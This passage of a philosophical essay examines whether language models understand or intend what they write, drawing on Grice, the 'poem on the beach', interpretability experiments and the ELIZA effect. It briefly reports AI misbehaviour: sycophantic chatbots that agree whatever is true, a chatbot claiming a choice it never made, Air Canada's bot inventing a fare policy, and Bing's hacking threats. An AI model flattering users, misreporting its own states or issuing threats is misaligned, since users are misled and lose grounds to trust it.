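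Even a clean success would count against only part of the argument. A system might link the expressions of two languages by lining up their patterns of relations, as Yuan and Søgaard did with pairs of Othello models. It could then translate "kiv" correctly without any way of finding out that it was raining. That would fit Bender and Koller's suggestion that accurate translation may not require understanding.

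AI systems now also do things that nobody thought of testing in 2020. Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026) reports in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* that on December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles a decades-old question in mathematics. When a globe spins, the points on its axis stay on the axis. The invariant subspace problem asks whether, in a similar way, every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional separable complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, larger than a single point and smaller than the whole space, into itself. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

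The proof is hard to dispute as evidence of capability. Mathematicians had failed for decades to find an answer, so the model can't have copied it from its training data, and nobody gets a proof like this by chance. If "stochastic parrot" implies that a system can only rearrange what people have already written, and so can't solve new problems, the description is false of this model. The proof doesn't show what a system can learn by predicting text alone, since Anthropic's models also go through post-training.

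It is less clear what the proof shows about meaning. Nobody has ever seen an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, so mathematicians know such spaces through definitions and what follows from them. Piantadosi and Hill think a model can get this kind of knowledge from text. If they are right about conceptual roles, a model that can find this proof understands a good deal about operators. A skeptic can point out that a proof checker also handles the symbols correctly, and few people would say that it understands them, but the checker only confirms steps that someone else has found. Anyone who thinks the model understands nothing about operators has to say what a mathematician has that it lacks, and the answer can't be that she has seen one. A skeptic could still give that answer for "coconut", since people have seen coconuts. The proof doesn't show whether the model could pick out a coconut,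 or whether it was trying to tell anybody anything when it wrote the paper.

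## Whether a model can intend to communicate

A language model might represent what words are about without intending to communicate, just as an actor testing a microphone can understand a sentence without trying to tell anybody anything. Anthropic's paper on the invariant subspace problem reads as if its author wanted to inform other mathematicians. Whether the model wanted to depends on what it takes to inform someone, and most philosophers who discuss this start from the work of Paul Grice.

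### Grice's conditions

In *Meaning* (1957), Grice distinguished two uses of the word "mean". Spots mean measles because measles causes them, regardless of what anyone wants. Three rings on a bus bell mean "the bus is full" because the conductor uses them to tell people so. Grice asked what the conductor does to give the rings this second kind of meaning.

To communicate, a person must intend to produce a belief in someone partly by getting them to recognize that intention. A murderer who leaves another man's handkerchief at the scene wants the detective to suspect that man, but he hides this intention, so he hasn't told the detective anything. Openness alone isn't enough. Somebody might openly show Mr. X a photograph of Mrs. X in another man's arms, but the photograph would convince Mr. X even if he had found it in the street. If the informant draws a picture instead, it can convince Mr.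 X only if he sees that the informant is trying to tell him something.

As *A framework for annotating and modelling intentions behind metaphor use* (2024) sets out the definition, it combines three intentions. A speaker means something by an utterance if she intends

- to produce a particular effect in the hearer, such as a belief;
- that the hearer recognize this intention;
- that the hearer's recognition help to bring the effect about.

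Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen with his blood thinner, and it replies that he shouldn't because the combination can cause serious bleeding. A pharmacist who gave this answer would meet all of Grice's conditions. She wants him to believe that the combination is dangerous, she wants him to see that she is telling him so, and she expects him to believe it largely because she says it.

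To intend the same effect, the chatbot would have to aim to give the man a particular belief. Stone and Stojnić doubt that chatbots have such aims. Training on human ratings favors text that scores well as the next part of a conversation, but the best-scoring text need not convey any particular message. When a user writes, "Which is right, P or Q? I think it's P," a flattering chatbot might reply "Yes, it's P" if P is right and "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right, because training has favored the word "yes" whatever it conveys. The scores also reflect the combined preferences of many paid raters rather than the beliefs of the man with the blood thinner.

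This is a good reason not to infer a chatbot's aims from its helpful answers. It is a weaker reason to conclude that the chatbot has no aims, because a trained system can pursue something other than what its training rewarded. In *Presence in Language Learning Models* (2023), Katz observes that a student's main intention in writing an essay is to complete the assignment and get a satisfactory grade. Yet a student who has been graded for years can still become someone who writes to convince people.

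The condition about recognition seems harder to meet. Stone and Stojnić ask what it would amount to in a system that maximizes a score. But it is also hard to say what it amounts to in a two-year-old who says "Doggy gone" to her father, and few people doubt that she is telling him something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore require only implicit intentions, which a speaker needn't be able to put into words. On their account, if Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she thinks a flying mammal is stuck there, that is enough for her to mean the animal rather than a cricket bat.

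Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models lack even implicit intentions. They say that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whether the text is about caves or cricket. This is true only where the word enters the network. Each layer then adjusts the list using the surrounding words, so the lists for the two kinds of bat soon differ. They also say that a model learns only to predict tokens, so any implicit intention it has must be to predict the next one. They describe fine-tuning with human feedback as much the same process, but reinforcement learning scores a whole reply instead of comparing each token with a correct one.

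Their point about randomness is better. Sita could choose among many sentences, but they would all express her belief about the bat. A chatbot picks each token partly by chance, so it may give one answer today and the opposite tomorrow. If it told one patient in ten that the combination was safe, it would be odd to say it was sharing its opinion with any of them. This objection is weaker when a model gives the same answer every time in different words.

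The last of Grice's conditions concerns why the man believes the answer. He may trust the chatbot because it is usually right, as he trusts a thermometer, without supposing that it is trying to tell him anything. He would then learn from its answer much as Mr. X learns from the photograph. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain knowledge from chatbots, although they conclude that the output has no meaning.

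### The poem on the beach

In *Against Theory* (1982), the literary critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagine someone walking along a beach who finds a stanza of a Wordsworth poem in the sand. She assumes that somebody wrote it. Then a wave recedes and leaves the second stanza below the first. She may decide that the sea is alive, or that Wordsworth's ghost is at work. If she instead explains the marks by something like erosion, Knapp and Michaels think the marks are no longer words.

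They wrote that "marks produced by chance are not words at all but only resemble them", a line quoted in *AI-generated podcasts* (2025), and they applied the point to computer-generated text too. They wanted to end literary theory, because if a text means exactly what its author intended, critics don't need a theory to connect its meaning to the author's intention.

The journal *Critical Inquiry* returned to the essay in June 2023 with *Again Theory*, a forum on language models that included Hannes Bajohr's "When in Doubt, Go to the Beach". According to Katz, Knapp and Michaels's point of view only lets us say that a chatbot's texts aren't really texts. He finds this limiting because it reduces the discussion to what kind of intention, if any, a machine has.

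In his contribution, *The Empirical Triumph of Theory* (2023), the literary scholar Ted Underwood draws nearly the opposite lesson. He argues that models which imitate a large body of writing, rather than any individual mind, support the view of Michel Foucault and other theorists that meaning is collective. He also points out a difference between *Against Theory* and the stochastic parrots paper. Bender and colleagues treat meaning and intent as separate when they argue that words need grounding in an intent, but Knapp and Michaels think the two are identical, so words need no such grounding.

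Underwood's evidence shows that a system can imitate language without modeling one author at a time, but not that the imitation means anything. Knapp and Michaels would say that the imitation only resembles language. GPT-3 continued whatever text it received. To turn it into ChatGPT, developers had to train it to distinguish its own words from the user's and to treat the user's words as instructions. Underwood therefore qualifies his argument, writing that even these models have to make inferences about speakers and intentions.

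The beach is also a poor comparison for a language model. If the sea produced a suitable new stanza whenever the walker asked for one, she would stop attributing the marks to erosion and look for something that connected the sea with English. Training on people's writing gives a model such a connection, so its sentences are not accidents, even if nobody intended them. Knapp and Michaels leave out this possibility because they consider only an agent or chance.

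Stone and Stojnić describe a doctor who types "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to remind his child about school, but sends it to a nurse by mistake. She gives a patient a test at four. The doctor did not intend this, but the nurse can fairly say that she followed his instructions. The case shows that a message's public meaning can differ from what its sender had in mind. It is less clear that a message can have a public meaning when nobody had anything in mind, since the doctor did mean to remind someone of something. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) suggests as a compromise that communicative intentions are one way for words to get their meaning, but that models' words get theirs in another way.

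### Meaning borrowed from the training text

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, distinguish two ways a word can have meaning. They start from the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that language models are a cultural technology, like the library or the printing press. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet because of what she is doing. The same word in a printed copy refers to him because the copy comes from what she wrote, even if a loose page blew into a broken photocopier and was copied by accident. Lederman and Mahowald call the biographer's meaning basic and the copy's derivative.

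Unlike photocopiers, though, language models write new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald use two simple programs to show how a new sentence could still have borrowed meaning. One copies single words at random from a collection of texts. If it happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", each word has a borrowed meaning, but nothing connects them, so Lederman and Mahowald judge that the string as a whole means nothing. The other takes a sentence that a person wrote and replaces the names, which might give "Barack Obama was born in 1564". They count this as meaningful, though false, because its structure also comes from a person's sentence.

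They think language models resemble the program that replaces names. A model trained on intelligible text reliably produces intelligible text, and one trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. So the output gets its intelligibility, and the meanings of its words, from the training text. If this is right, a chatbot's warning about ibuprofen can be a meaningful English sentence without the chatbot intending anything.

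Names that a model makes up are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4, to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name and state true facts using that name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", plausibly Robespierre, who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, took part in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Presumably nobody in the training text had ever called him Marion Starlight, so the model can't have borrowed the name's reference from there. Lederman and Mahowald also describe a harder case, in which a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts. No earlier writer could have referred to those parts, because they didn't exist before the model drew them.

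Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people whose intentions might supply the reference, and raise a difficulty for each:

- The raters who helped to train the model, though a model without such training could probably make up names just as well.
- The developers, though one team might build a model to measure how probable sentences are and another might build the same model as a chatbot, and it would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred.
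- The user who wrote the prompt, though a random process could have produced the same prompt.
- The readers. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising answer, but they worry that it would also give meaning to marks that the wind makes in sand.

The example about random prompts is weak because anyone who thinks the user's intention matters can deny that the name refers when there is no user. We can also explain how the name refers without appealing to intention. The phrase "the tallest person in Norway" picks somebody out even if nobody knows who it is. Similarly, "Marion Starlight" may pick out whoever fits the facts given around it, and the words for those facts all have borrowed meanings.

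Lederman and Mahowald prefer to take seriously the possibility that ChatGPT intended "Marion Starlight" as a name for Robespierre. They appeal to interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if supposing that it has them explains its behavior well. We can predict what a woman will do far more simply by supposing that she wants coffee than by describing her cells, but supposing that an apple wants to reach the ground doesn't predict its fall any better than gravity does. Supposing that ChatGPT intended to call Robespierre "Marion Starlight" would explain what it wrote and predict how it would answer further questions. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that models have intentions.

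### Intentions that belong to a character

If the model intended the name to refer to Robespierre, it must have settled on him at some point. In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds describe a game of twenty questions that gives some reason to doubt that it did. The chatbot says it has thought of an object and answers the user's questions with yes or no. When the user gives up, it names an object that fits all its answers. But if the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits them just as well. It had never settled on one object, although it said it had.

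Someone could test "Marion Starlight" in the same way by stopping the text after the first fact and having the model continue it many times. If some continuations described Robespierre and others described Danton, the name didn't refer to either when it first appeared. Many newer chatbots write out some reasoning before they reply. If such a chatbot writes "violin" in its reasoning, it can give the same answer however often the user regenerates the reply.

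Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a chatbot plays the part of a helpful assistant, and that the beliefs and intentions belong to that character. This lets people say that a chatbot "believes" or "intends" something without meaning it literally. In the reply to the woman who missed her interview, the assistant is sorry in the way that Hamlet is angry. An actor who plays Hamlet also has intentions of his own, such as to move the audience, but on this account there is no such actor behind the assistant.

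The comparison works well for feelings, but less well for aims. When the assistant deletes a file, the file is really deleted, whereas the actor playing Hamlet only pretends to stab Polonius. Shanahan and colleagues themselves warn that a character's threats could lead to real harm. An AI agent may also work on a task for hours, find that one method fails and try another. If the character's aim explains each of these steps, an interpretationist will say that the system has that aim. Someone who denies this needs to explain what having an aim involves beyond being guided by it.

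### What Bender grants, and what post-training adds

In *Meaning making with artificial interlocutors and risks of language technology*, slides for a talk at the University of California, Irvine, Bender (2024) writes that artificial agents have "at best limited capacity for communicative intent" and that some language systems have none. This is a weaker claim than the one people usually attribute to her, that machines have no communicative intent at all.

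| System | Communicative intent | Ability to recognize a person's intent |
|---|---|---|
| "Dogs must be carried" sign | None; it represents the intent of the people who put it up | None |
| Calculator | Probably none; it represents people's intent to provide accurate answers | Limited to the wish to know a result |
| Flight-booking program | To get the details of a trip and provide matching flights | Limited to the actions it can take |
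| ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot | Perhaps to produce engaging text on the topic, but this is "tenuous" | Not rated |
| Chatbots based on language models | At most to engage the user or continue the text plausibly, without commitment to the content | None |

The flight-booking program is the clearest case of a limited capacity to intend to communicate. It asks where the user is going because it has to fill in a destination, and "Oslo" corresponds to an entry in its database. ELIZA's aim, by contrast, has little to do with what its sentences mean. As Bender describes them, newer chatbots are much more like ELIZA than like the flight-booking program.

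That description doesn't fit a language model that books flights. The model asks for the date because it can't reserve a seat without one, and its developers may have trained it with rewards for getting people on the right plane. Bender could reply that programmers wrote the older program's questions for a purpose, while nobody chose the language model's questions. But then the intent seems to belong to the programmers, just as the intent behind the sign belongs to whoever put it up. If the older program has an intent of its own because of what its questions help it do, so does a language model that uses its questions in the same way.

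Bender also asks who is accountable for what a machine produces. Her slides include a conversation in which A wonders whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. B says yes. When A takes this as advice to bring the umbrella, B objects, "I didn't say that." B is still on record as saying that it is raining, and if it isn't, B was lying or misinformed. It is less clear who is on record when a chatbot answers. In February 2024, Air Canada had to honor a bereavement fare policy that its chatbot had made up.

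Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn's *AI Assertion* holds that a system can assert something only if its output has the function of describing how things are and the people it deals with can sanction it when the output is false. A text predictor before post-training doesn't meet the first condition. A model trained to give correct answers may meet it, but Butlin and Viebahn argue that users can't sanction the model in the relevant way. A pharmacist who gives false advice can lose her patients' trust and her job. Developers can retrain a chatbot, but it has no standing among its users to protect. Butlin and Viebahn also discuss assertions that a system makes on someone's behalf, which seems to describe the Air Canada case well, since the airline had to keep a promise it made through its chatbot.

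Post-training matters even to people who don't think it produces intentions. Cheng and Cotterell say that human ratings add a signal about communicative success that raw text lacks. Stone and Stojnić think such ratings combine so many things that a high score needn't mean the reader understood or believed the text. They extend this objection to chatbots that reason before replying or use documents from other programs, because they think the same scoring still guides what the model writes.

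Both descriptions of the ratings are fair, but neither settles whether a chatbot has intentions. Wasps have stripes because birds that learned the pattern left striped insects alone. The stripes have the function of warning birds, but no wasp intends to warn anyone. A chatbot's replies can likewise have the function of informing people because training favored replies that did. For the chatbot to intend this, something inside it would have to represent the result and help bring it about, which researchers can look for.

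### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Jin and Rinard found some evidence that a model can aim further ahead than the next token, although people sometimes infer that it can't because it writes one token at a time. The internal states of their small network contained information about commands it hadn't written yet. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) tested the idea on a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, by asking it to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

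The researchers broke the network's activity into features, patterns that each tend to represent something recognizable. At the end of the first line, before the model began the second, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at that point, the model ended the second line with "habit" instead. When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a different line that ended in "green". Across 25 poems, adding a feature for a chosen word made the line end with that word about 70 percent of the time.

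So the model had picked out possible endings in advance, and the choice affected the words that led up to them. This is strong evidence that writing one token at a time is compatible with planning. It also bears on Stone and Stojnić's argument that someone who forms an intention commits herself to an outcome and stops considering plans that conflict with it. They doubt that chatbots make such commitments. The model kept two endings available, but when the researchers changed the target, it usually found a suitable way to reach the new one. However, the target was a word. A program that fills in crosswords also chooses words to fit later ones, so the experiment doesn't show that the model was trying to affect a reader.

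Another test in the same study is closer to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of an implicit intention. The researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". Features for Texas were active as it produced the answer. When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the answer became "Sacramento". So an internal state that stands for Texas helps explain what the model wrote, much as Sita's thought about a flying mammal explains what she says. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that this internal state isn't a thought about Texas, because nothing connects the model with the place. But to deny the intention, they would then be relying on their claim that the model doesn't understand the word, and the way it processes text would no longer give them a separate argument.

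### Disowning a word

People can usually tell a slip of the tongue from something they meant to say. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether a model can do anything similar. He gave Claude models a sentence about a crooked painting and inserted an unrelated word, "bread", as their reply. When he asked in the next turn whether they had meant to say that, they usually apologized and called the word an accident.

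A model could do this just by noticing that "bread" doesn't fit the sentence. So Lindsey repeated the test with the same conversation, but added the pattern for "bread" to the model's internal activity before the reply. The model then accepted the word as its own more often, and sometimes made up a reason for having said it. Adding the pattern for a different word didn't have this effect.

The result suggests that the model's answer depends partly on its own earlier states and not only on rereading the conversation, but those states may not have been intentions. The added pattern may have made "bread" seem a likely next word, and the model may accept words it would have predicted and disown the rest. It would still be checking itself, but it's possible to predict a word without meaning to say it, as a woman might when she hears her husband start a familiar story. The made-up reasons also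 call for caution, because they show that a model can give what seems a sincere explanation of an intention that the experimenter put there.

In a related test, Lindsey added a concept to the model's activity and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected and named the concept only about 20 percent of the time. Ely Hahami and colleagues repeated this test on a much smaller open model from Meta in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) and also got 20 percent. But the ability largely disappeared when they changed the task slightly, for example by asking the model to choose the concept from a list. The model was better at judging how strongly the concept had been added, with up to 70 percent accuracy compared with 25 percent for guessing. These results are a reason not to rely on models' reports about their intentions, though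 Hahami and colleagues didn't repeat the test with the word "bread".

### Taking account of the reader

In Grice's account, a speaker tries to affect a particular hearer, but none of these experiments gave the model a reader whose beliefs mattered. Even Underwood, who defended the models, wrote in *Latent spaces of culture* (2021) that they didn't yet represent their own purposes or the other person's state of mind.

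There is some evidence that language models represent what a person wants when sending a message. In *They Infer What You Meant* (2026), Kwon examined how models process messages such as one sharing a finished project, where the sender may want either recognition or an evaluation. Kwon trained a simple probe to distinguish the two from a model's internal states, and it worked in six models from four families. It also worked in versions of the models that hadn't gone through post-training, so learning to predict text seems to be enough for a model to represent this difference. The information was present several layers before it affected the output.

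Yet three of the six models often didn't act on the user's intent by default. They would criticize the code of someone who only wanted to share it. The result still counts against Bender's flat "No" to the question of whether a chatbot like ChatGPT can recognize communicative intent, at least for this kind of intent. It is weaker evidence about whether the model has an intent of its own, because recognizing someone else's intent is different from having one.

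In an experiment closer to Grice's account, researchers would change what a model represents about the reader's beliefs and test whether its answer changes. Suppose they made the chatbot represent the man as already knowing about the bleeding but not about safer painkillers, without changing his question. If the chatbot then left out the warning and told him which painkillers he could take, that would be good evidence that it chooses its words for their effect on what he believes. This result still wouldn't show that the chatbot wants him to recognize that purpose, or that it expects him to believe the answer because it is the one telling him.

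## Why readers imagine a mind behind fluent text

A woman tells a chatbot that she missed her interview, and its reply makes her feel that it is sorry for her, though she knows nothing about its internal states. Bender and Koller think she would have this impression whether or not the chatbot meant anything, because of the way people interpret language. If so, her impression is poor evidence that the chatbot meant anything.

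### How listeners work out what someone means

English speakers talk about communication as though words carried ideas from one head to another. We say that we put thoughts into words, get ideas across and find things in a text. The linguist Michael Reddy called this picture the conduit metaphor in a 1979 essay. In a passage quoted in McCarty (2006), *problematic metaphors*, he argues that a library holds only patterns of marks, rather than ideas, and that a reader with the right skills and experience can use them to build thoughts resembling those of people long dead. The conduit metaphor leaves the reader almost nothing to do, but Reddy considers her job difficult and creative because she must form and test hypotheses about what the writer had in mind.

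Reddy's alternative is a story about people who live in walled compounds and can exchange only drawings of their tools, not the tools themselves. A man whose compound is full of trees designs a rake for clearing leaves and sends a drawing to his neighbor. The neighbor, whose compound is mostly rocks, builds a heavy stone version and uses it to dig up rocks. They may discover the misunderstanding after exchanging many more drawings.

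Bender and Koller cite Reddy for the claim that communication depends on an active listener, and take their examples from Herbert Clark. One is "The photographer asked me to do a Napoleon." The listener has to realize that the speaker was asked to pose with one hand inside the coat. She can do this because she has seen portraits of Napoleon, knows that photographers ask people to pose, and assumes the speaker expects her to know both. A listener who had never seen a picture of Napoleon would not understand the request, even if her English were excellent.

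Common ground is what two people know and know that they share. *Changing Ideas about Reference* (Clark and Bangerter, 2004) begins its history of research on reference with the simple view that a speaker refers to a dog by producing the right expression, intending it to pick out the dog for her listener. Experiments made this view look too simple. In 1986, Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs asked pairs of people who couldn't see each other to put twelve abstract figures in the same order. In the first round, one speaker described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, but by the sixth round it was "the ice skater". The average description shrank from about 41 words to about 8. The short phrases worked because the partners had arrived at them together.

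Readers use the same skills on authors they have never met. Bender and colleagues write that when we don't know who produced a text, we build a partial model of that person and of what they think we share with them. This can go badly wrong when a machine comes between writer and reader. In one of their examples, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man who had posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, after translation software rendered it in Hebrew as "attack them". The police were right that somebody had meant something by the post, but they misunderstood what he meant, and nothing in the fluent Hebrew would have shown them the error.

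### What a reader adds to one reply

The conventions of English take the woman only part of the way to what she gets from the chatbot's reply about her missed interview.

| Words | What English supplies | What she supplies |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry" | The speaker feels regret or sympathy | It is sympathy and not an apology, and it comes from someone who has taken in what happened to her |
| "that must be frustrating" | Something is very probably frustrating | "That" is mainly the lost interview, and the speaker has imagined being in her position |
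| "Would you like help" | A question about what she wants | It is an offer, and the speaker will do the helping |
| "writing to the interviewer" | Composing a message to a person who interviews | This is the person she was due to meet today, and the message should ask for another date |

Much of the right-hand column concerns her situation. She is right about which interviewer it is and what the message should ask for, whatever produced the reply. Only some entries require a mind behind the reply, such as the idea that someone has imagined being in her position, and the critics object to those.

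In the octopus paper, Bender and Koller argue that O's messages seem meaningful only because "A can make sense of them". People who produce English sentences usually mean something by them, so when the octopus O replies "Cool idea, great job!", A assumes that O does too. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* warns of the "ersatz fluency and coherence" of language models. It argues that if one side of a conversation has no meaning to convey, the other side's sense of having grasped an implicit meaning is an illusion. In *What AI Is Really Doing to Your Job*, Bender and Hanna call this effect a parlor trick. They write that we "instinctively and reflexively" interpret words by inferring what the person behind them was trying to convey, and that the trick relies on this habit.

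The octopus is an odd illustration of this because O, who is lonely and wants company, does have a mind. A is right that there is a mind at the other end, but wrong about whose it is and what it means by "Cool idea". The story shows how a reader can attribute to a real mind an intent it doesn't have, which is a different mistake from imagining a mind where there is none.

Bender also claims more than her argument supports when she says that people do "all of the work" in making sense of a computer's words. If readers did all of it, any fluent reply would make as much sense to them as any other. But the woman would be baffled if the chatbot answered her with a warning about ibuprofen and blood thinners. She can make sense of the actual reply partly because it fits her message. To produce it, the system had to connect a missed interview with an interviewer she might write to. "Cool idea, great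 job!" fits almost any message that describes a project, so the reader of that reply does contribute nearly everything. How much readers contribute varies with the system, and they probably contributed most with one of the earliest.

### ELIZA

ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published in 1966, searches the user's sentence for a keyword and rearranges the sentence according to a rule attached to that word. Weizenbaum (1966) compares it to a foreigner with a good ear and very little English. Someone tells him, "I am very unhappy these days." He understands only "I am", but he can replace it with "How long have you been" and sound sympathetic. Another rule finds "you" and "me" in "It seems that you hate me", keeps the words between them, and produces "What makes you think I hate you". When the program finds no keyword, it makes an empty remark or returns to something the user typed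 earlier.

ELIZA's best-known set of rules imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who encourages patients largely by reflecting their own words back to them. Weizenbaum chose this role because a psychiatrist can appear to know nothing about the world. A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes the question has a purpose, not that his psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum points out that the patient makes this assumption himself, and that it preserves his sense of being understood whether or not it is true. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he later told the writer Pamela McCorduck that people need an illusion of mutual understanding even in serious discussions with each other, because nobody can fully probe another person's understanding.

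Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA and knew it was just a program. Yet when she tried it, she typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room. In a 1976 book, he wrote that he was alarmed to find that short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Some psychiatrists near MIT, whom he called "instant converts", urged him to develop the program for treatment. The tendency to read far more understanding into a computer's words than the program warrants is now called the ELIZA effect.

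The story of Weizenbaum's secretary is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because someone can want privacy without believing that the machine is listening. Most people would also ask someone to stop reading over their shoulder while they wrote in a diary. Berry and Ciston (2024), in *Weizenbaum's secretary*, searched the archives for her and for the "young lady" whose conversation with ELIZA Weizenbaum printed. They found several versions of that conversation and think Weizenbaum probably drew on more than one session. The user hopes to get along with her father in a transcript from March 1965, but with her mother in the published text. Weizenbaum also wrote in his 1966 paper that some subjects were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, a remark quoted in Smithsonian magazine. That remark is more relevant, although he gave no numbers.

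A year later, Weizenbaum (1967) described the effect more carefully in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*. New users were told to imagine a problem, pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist and never step out of the role. If they did, the replies quickly got worse. He wrote that the user does much to clothe the replies "in vestments of plausibility", but won't defend the illusion "against all odds". An odd reply may even raise the user's opinion of his partner at first, because he looks for a clever reason behind it. But when he has to explain away too much, he decides that his partner isn't so smart after all.

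ELIZA's users assumed it had a mind on very little evidence, then dropped that assumption when its replies stopped fitting the conversation. Modern chatbots seldom give users that reason to doubt, at least in short conversations.

### Triangles and polite computer users

People describe things as if they had minds even when no language is involved. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box, and asked what had happened. Only one described it almost entirely in geometric terms. The rest described characters, usually in a fight or a chase. Bender cites the experiment to suggest that we must do this much more with language. But Heider and Simmel had arranged the movements, so a viewer who saw a chase was not inventing everything. The students may also have been telling the story the film seemed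 to suggest, without believing that a triangle could be angry.

Researchers at Stanford tested social behavior more directly in the 1990s. They took established findings about how people treat one another, replaced one of the people with a computer, and repeated the experiments. For example, people are more polite about someone's work when that person asks for their opinion, and Reeves and Nass (1996) report that people do the same with computers. Participants worked with a computer and then answered 21 questions about its performance. A third answered on the same machine, a third on another machine across the room, and a third on paper. Those who answered on the machine they were rating gave it significantly better ratings.

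In experiments, very small cues led people to respond to computers socially. Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995), in *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, reported that 48 participants responded to a dominant or submissive style in a computer as they would in a person. Other experiments, reviewed in *Talking body* (2024), found that people preferred computers that flattered them and thought better of one described as a teammate.

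The researchers who produced these results rejected the apparent explanation that people were imagining minds in desktop computers. Nass and Moon argued that anthropomorphism couldn't account for the findings and attributed them instead to overlearned habits that people apply without thinking, much as someone might apologize after bumping into a chair. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) likewise note that the politeness can occur without conscious awareness. The experiments therefore support the critics' view that social responses to machines are automatic, but they are poor evidence that those responses involve imagining a mind.

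The habit may also fade. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the original study and found that participants no longer treated the computer as if it were human. (CASA stands for "computers are social actors".) Heyselaar suggests that the effect may hold only for new kinds of technology. A study of robots, *One size fits all?* (2026), used a task that measures whether people leave others a choice, for instance by taking one of several identical pens instead of the only one in a different color. Participants were less considerate toward robots than people are toward each other. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) predicts that the effect will persist with chatbots, which are newer than desktop computers and give richer social cues. That is plausible, but if novelty is part of the explanation, people who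 grow up with chatbots may respond to them differently.

### Choosing the machine over the person

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had participants hold two text conversations at once for five minutes, one with a person and one with a computer system, and then say which was the person.

| System | How often participants chose it as the human |
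|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a particular kind of person | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, with the same instructions | 56% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without those instructions | 21% |

People picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a real person nearly three times out of four when its instructions told it to be an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without that persona, they picked it 36 percent of the time. The model wrote fluent English in both versions, so participants were responding to more than fluency. They were looking for signs of a certain sort of person, which a chatbot's developers can choose to provide or leave out.

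ELIZA's result is hard to interpret because everyone had to choose, so a participant who was unsure might have picked it by guessing, or because it seemed too clumsy to be a modern AI. For the same reason, the 73 percent doesn't measure how many people would see a mind in GPT-4.5 if they knew what it was. The figure does show that the impression of talking to a human was no guide to which partner was human.

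Surveys ask people about systems they know to be machines. In *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models* (2024), Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 US residents how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences. About two-thirds chose something above the bottom of the scale. This doesn't show that most people think ChatGPT is conscious, as is often claimed, because a person who considers experience very unlikely but can't rule it out would also choose something above the bottom. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025), Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues asked a more direct question and found that about one in five US adults in 2023 believed some existing AI system was sentient.

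Colombatto and Fleming also found that the more people used ChatGPT, the more experience they attributed to it. One would expect the opposite if familiarity weakened the effect, as it seems to have done with desktop computers. The survey can't establish which came first. Using a chatbot may lead people to see a mind in it, or people who see a mind in it may enjoy using it more.

### Voices and the word "I"

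ELIZA was designed to play a psychiatrist, which made its lack of understanding look like a therapist's technique. Current chatbots also have many design features that suggest a mind. They write "I", apologize, express enthusiasm and sometimes speak aloud in a warm voice. Text prediction doesn't require any of this. The same underlying model could produce "No trains run after midnight" instead of "I'm afraid I couldn't find any trains after midnight".

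Michelle Cohn and colleagues tested two of these features in *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), an online experiment with 2,165 people in the United States. Participants read answers that appeared to come from a language model, and some also heard them spoken. The system called itself either "I" or "the system". Participants who heard a voice described the system in more human terms and rated its information as more accurate. The word "I" also raised ratings of accuracy and lowered ratings of risk, but only for one topic. On this evidence the voice matters more than the pronoun, which is perhaps surprising given how much critics have written about the pronoun.

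In an interview for *You Are Not a Parrot* (Weil, 2023), Bender said that we have learned to build machines that generate text mindlessly, "but we haven't learned how to stop imagining the mind behind it". She and Weil were discussing a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the reporter Kevin Roose that it could hack into any system on the internet. Bender said people could respond by treating the chatbot as an agent with ill will, or by noticing that its makers had built something that encourages them to see one. The second response is good advice about the impression of a mind, but it doesn't address the harm the chatbot could cause. A system that writes threats and can also run commands may do damage whether or not it has any ill will.

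### What a label changes

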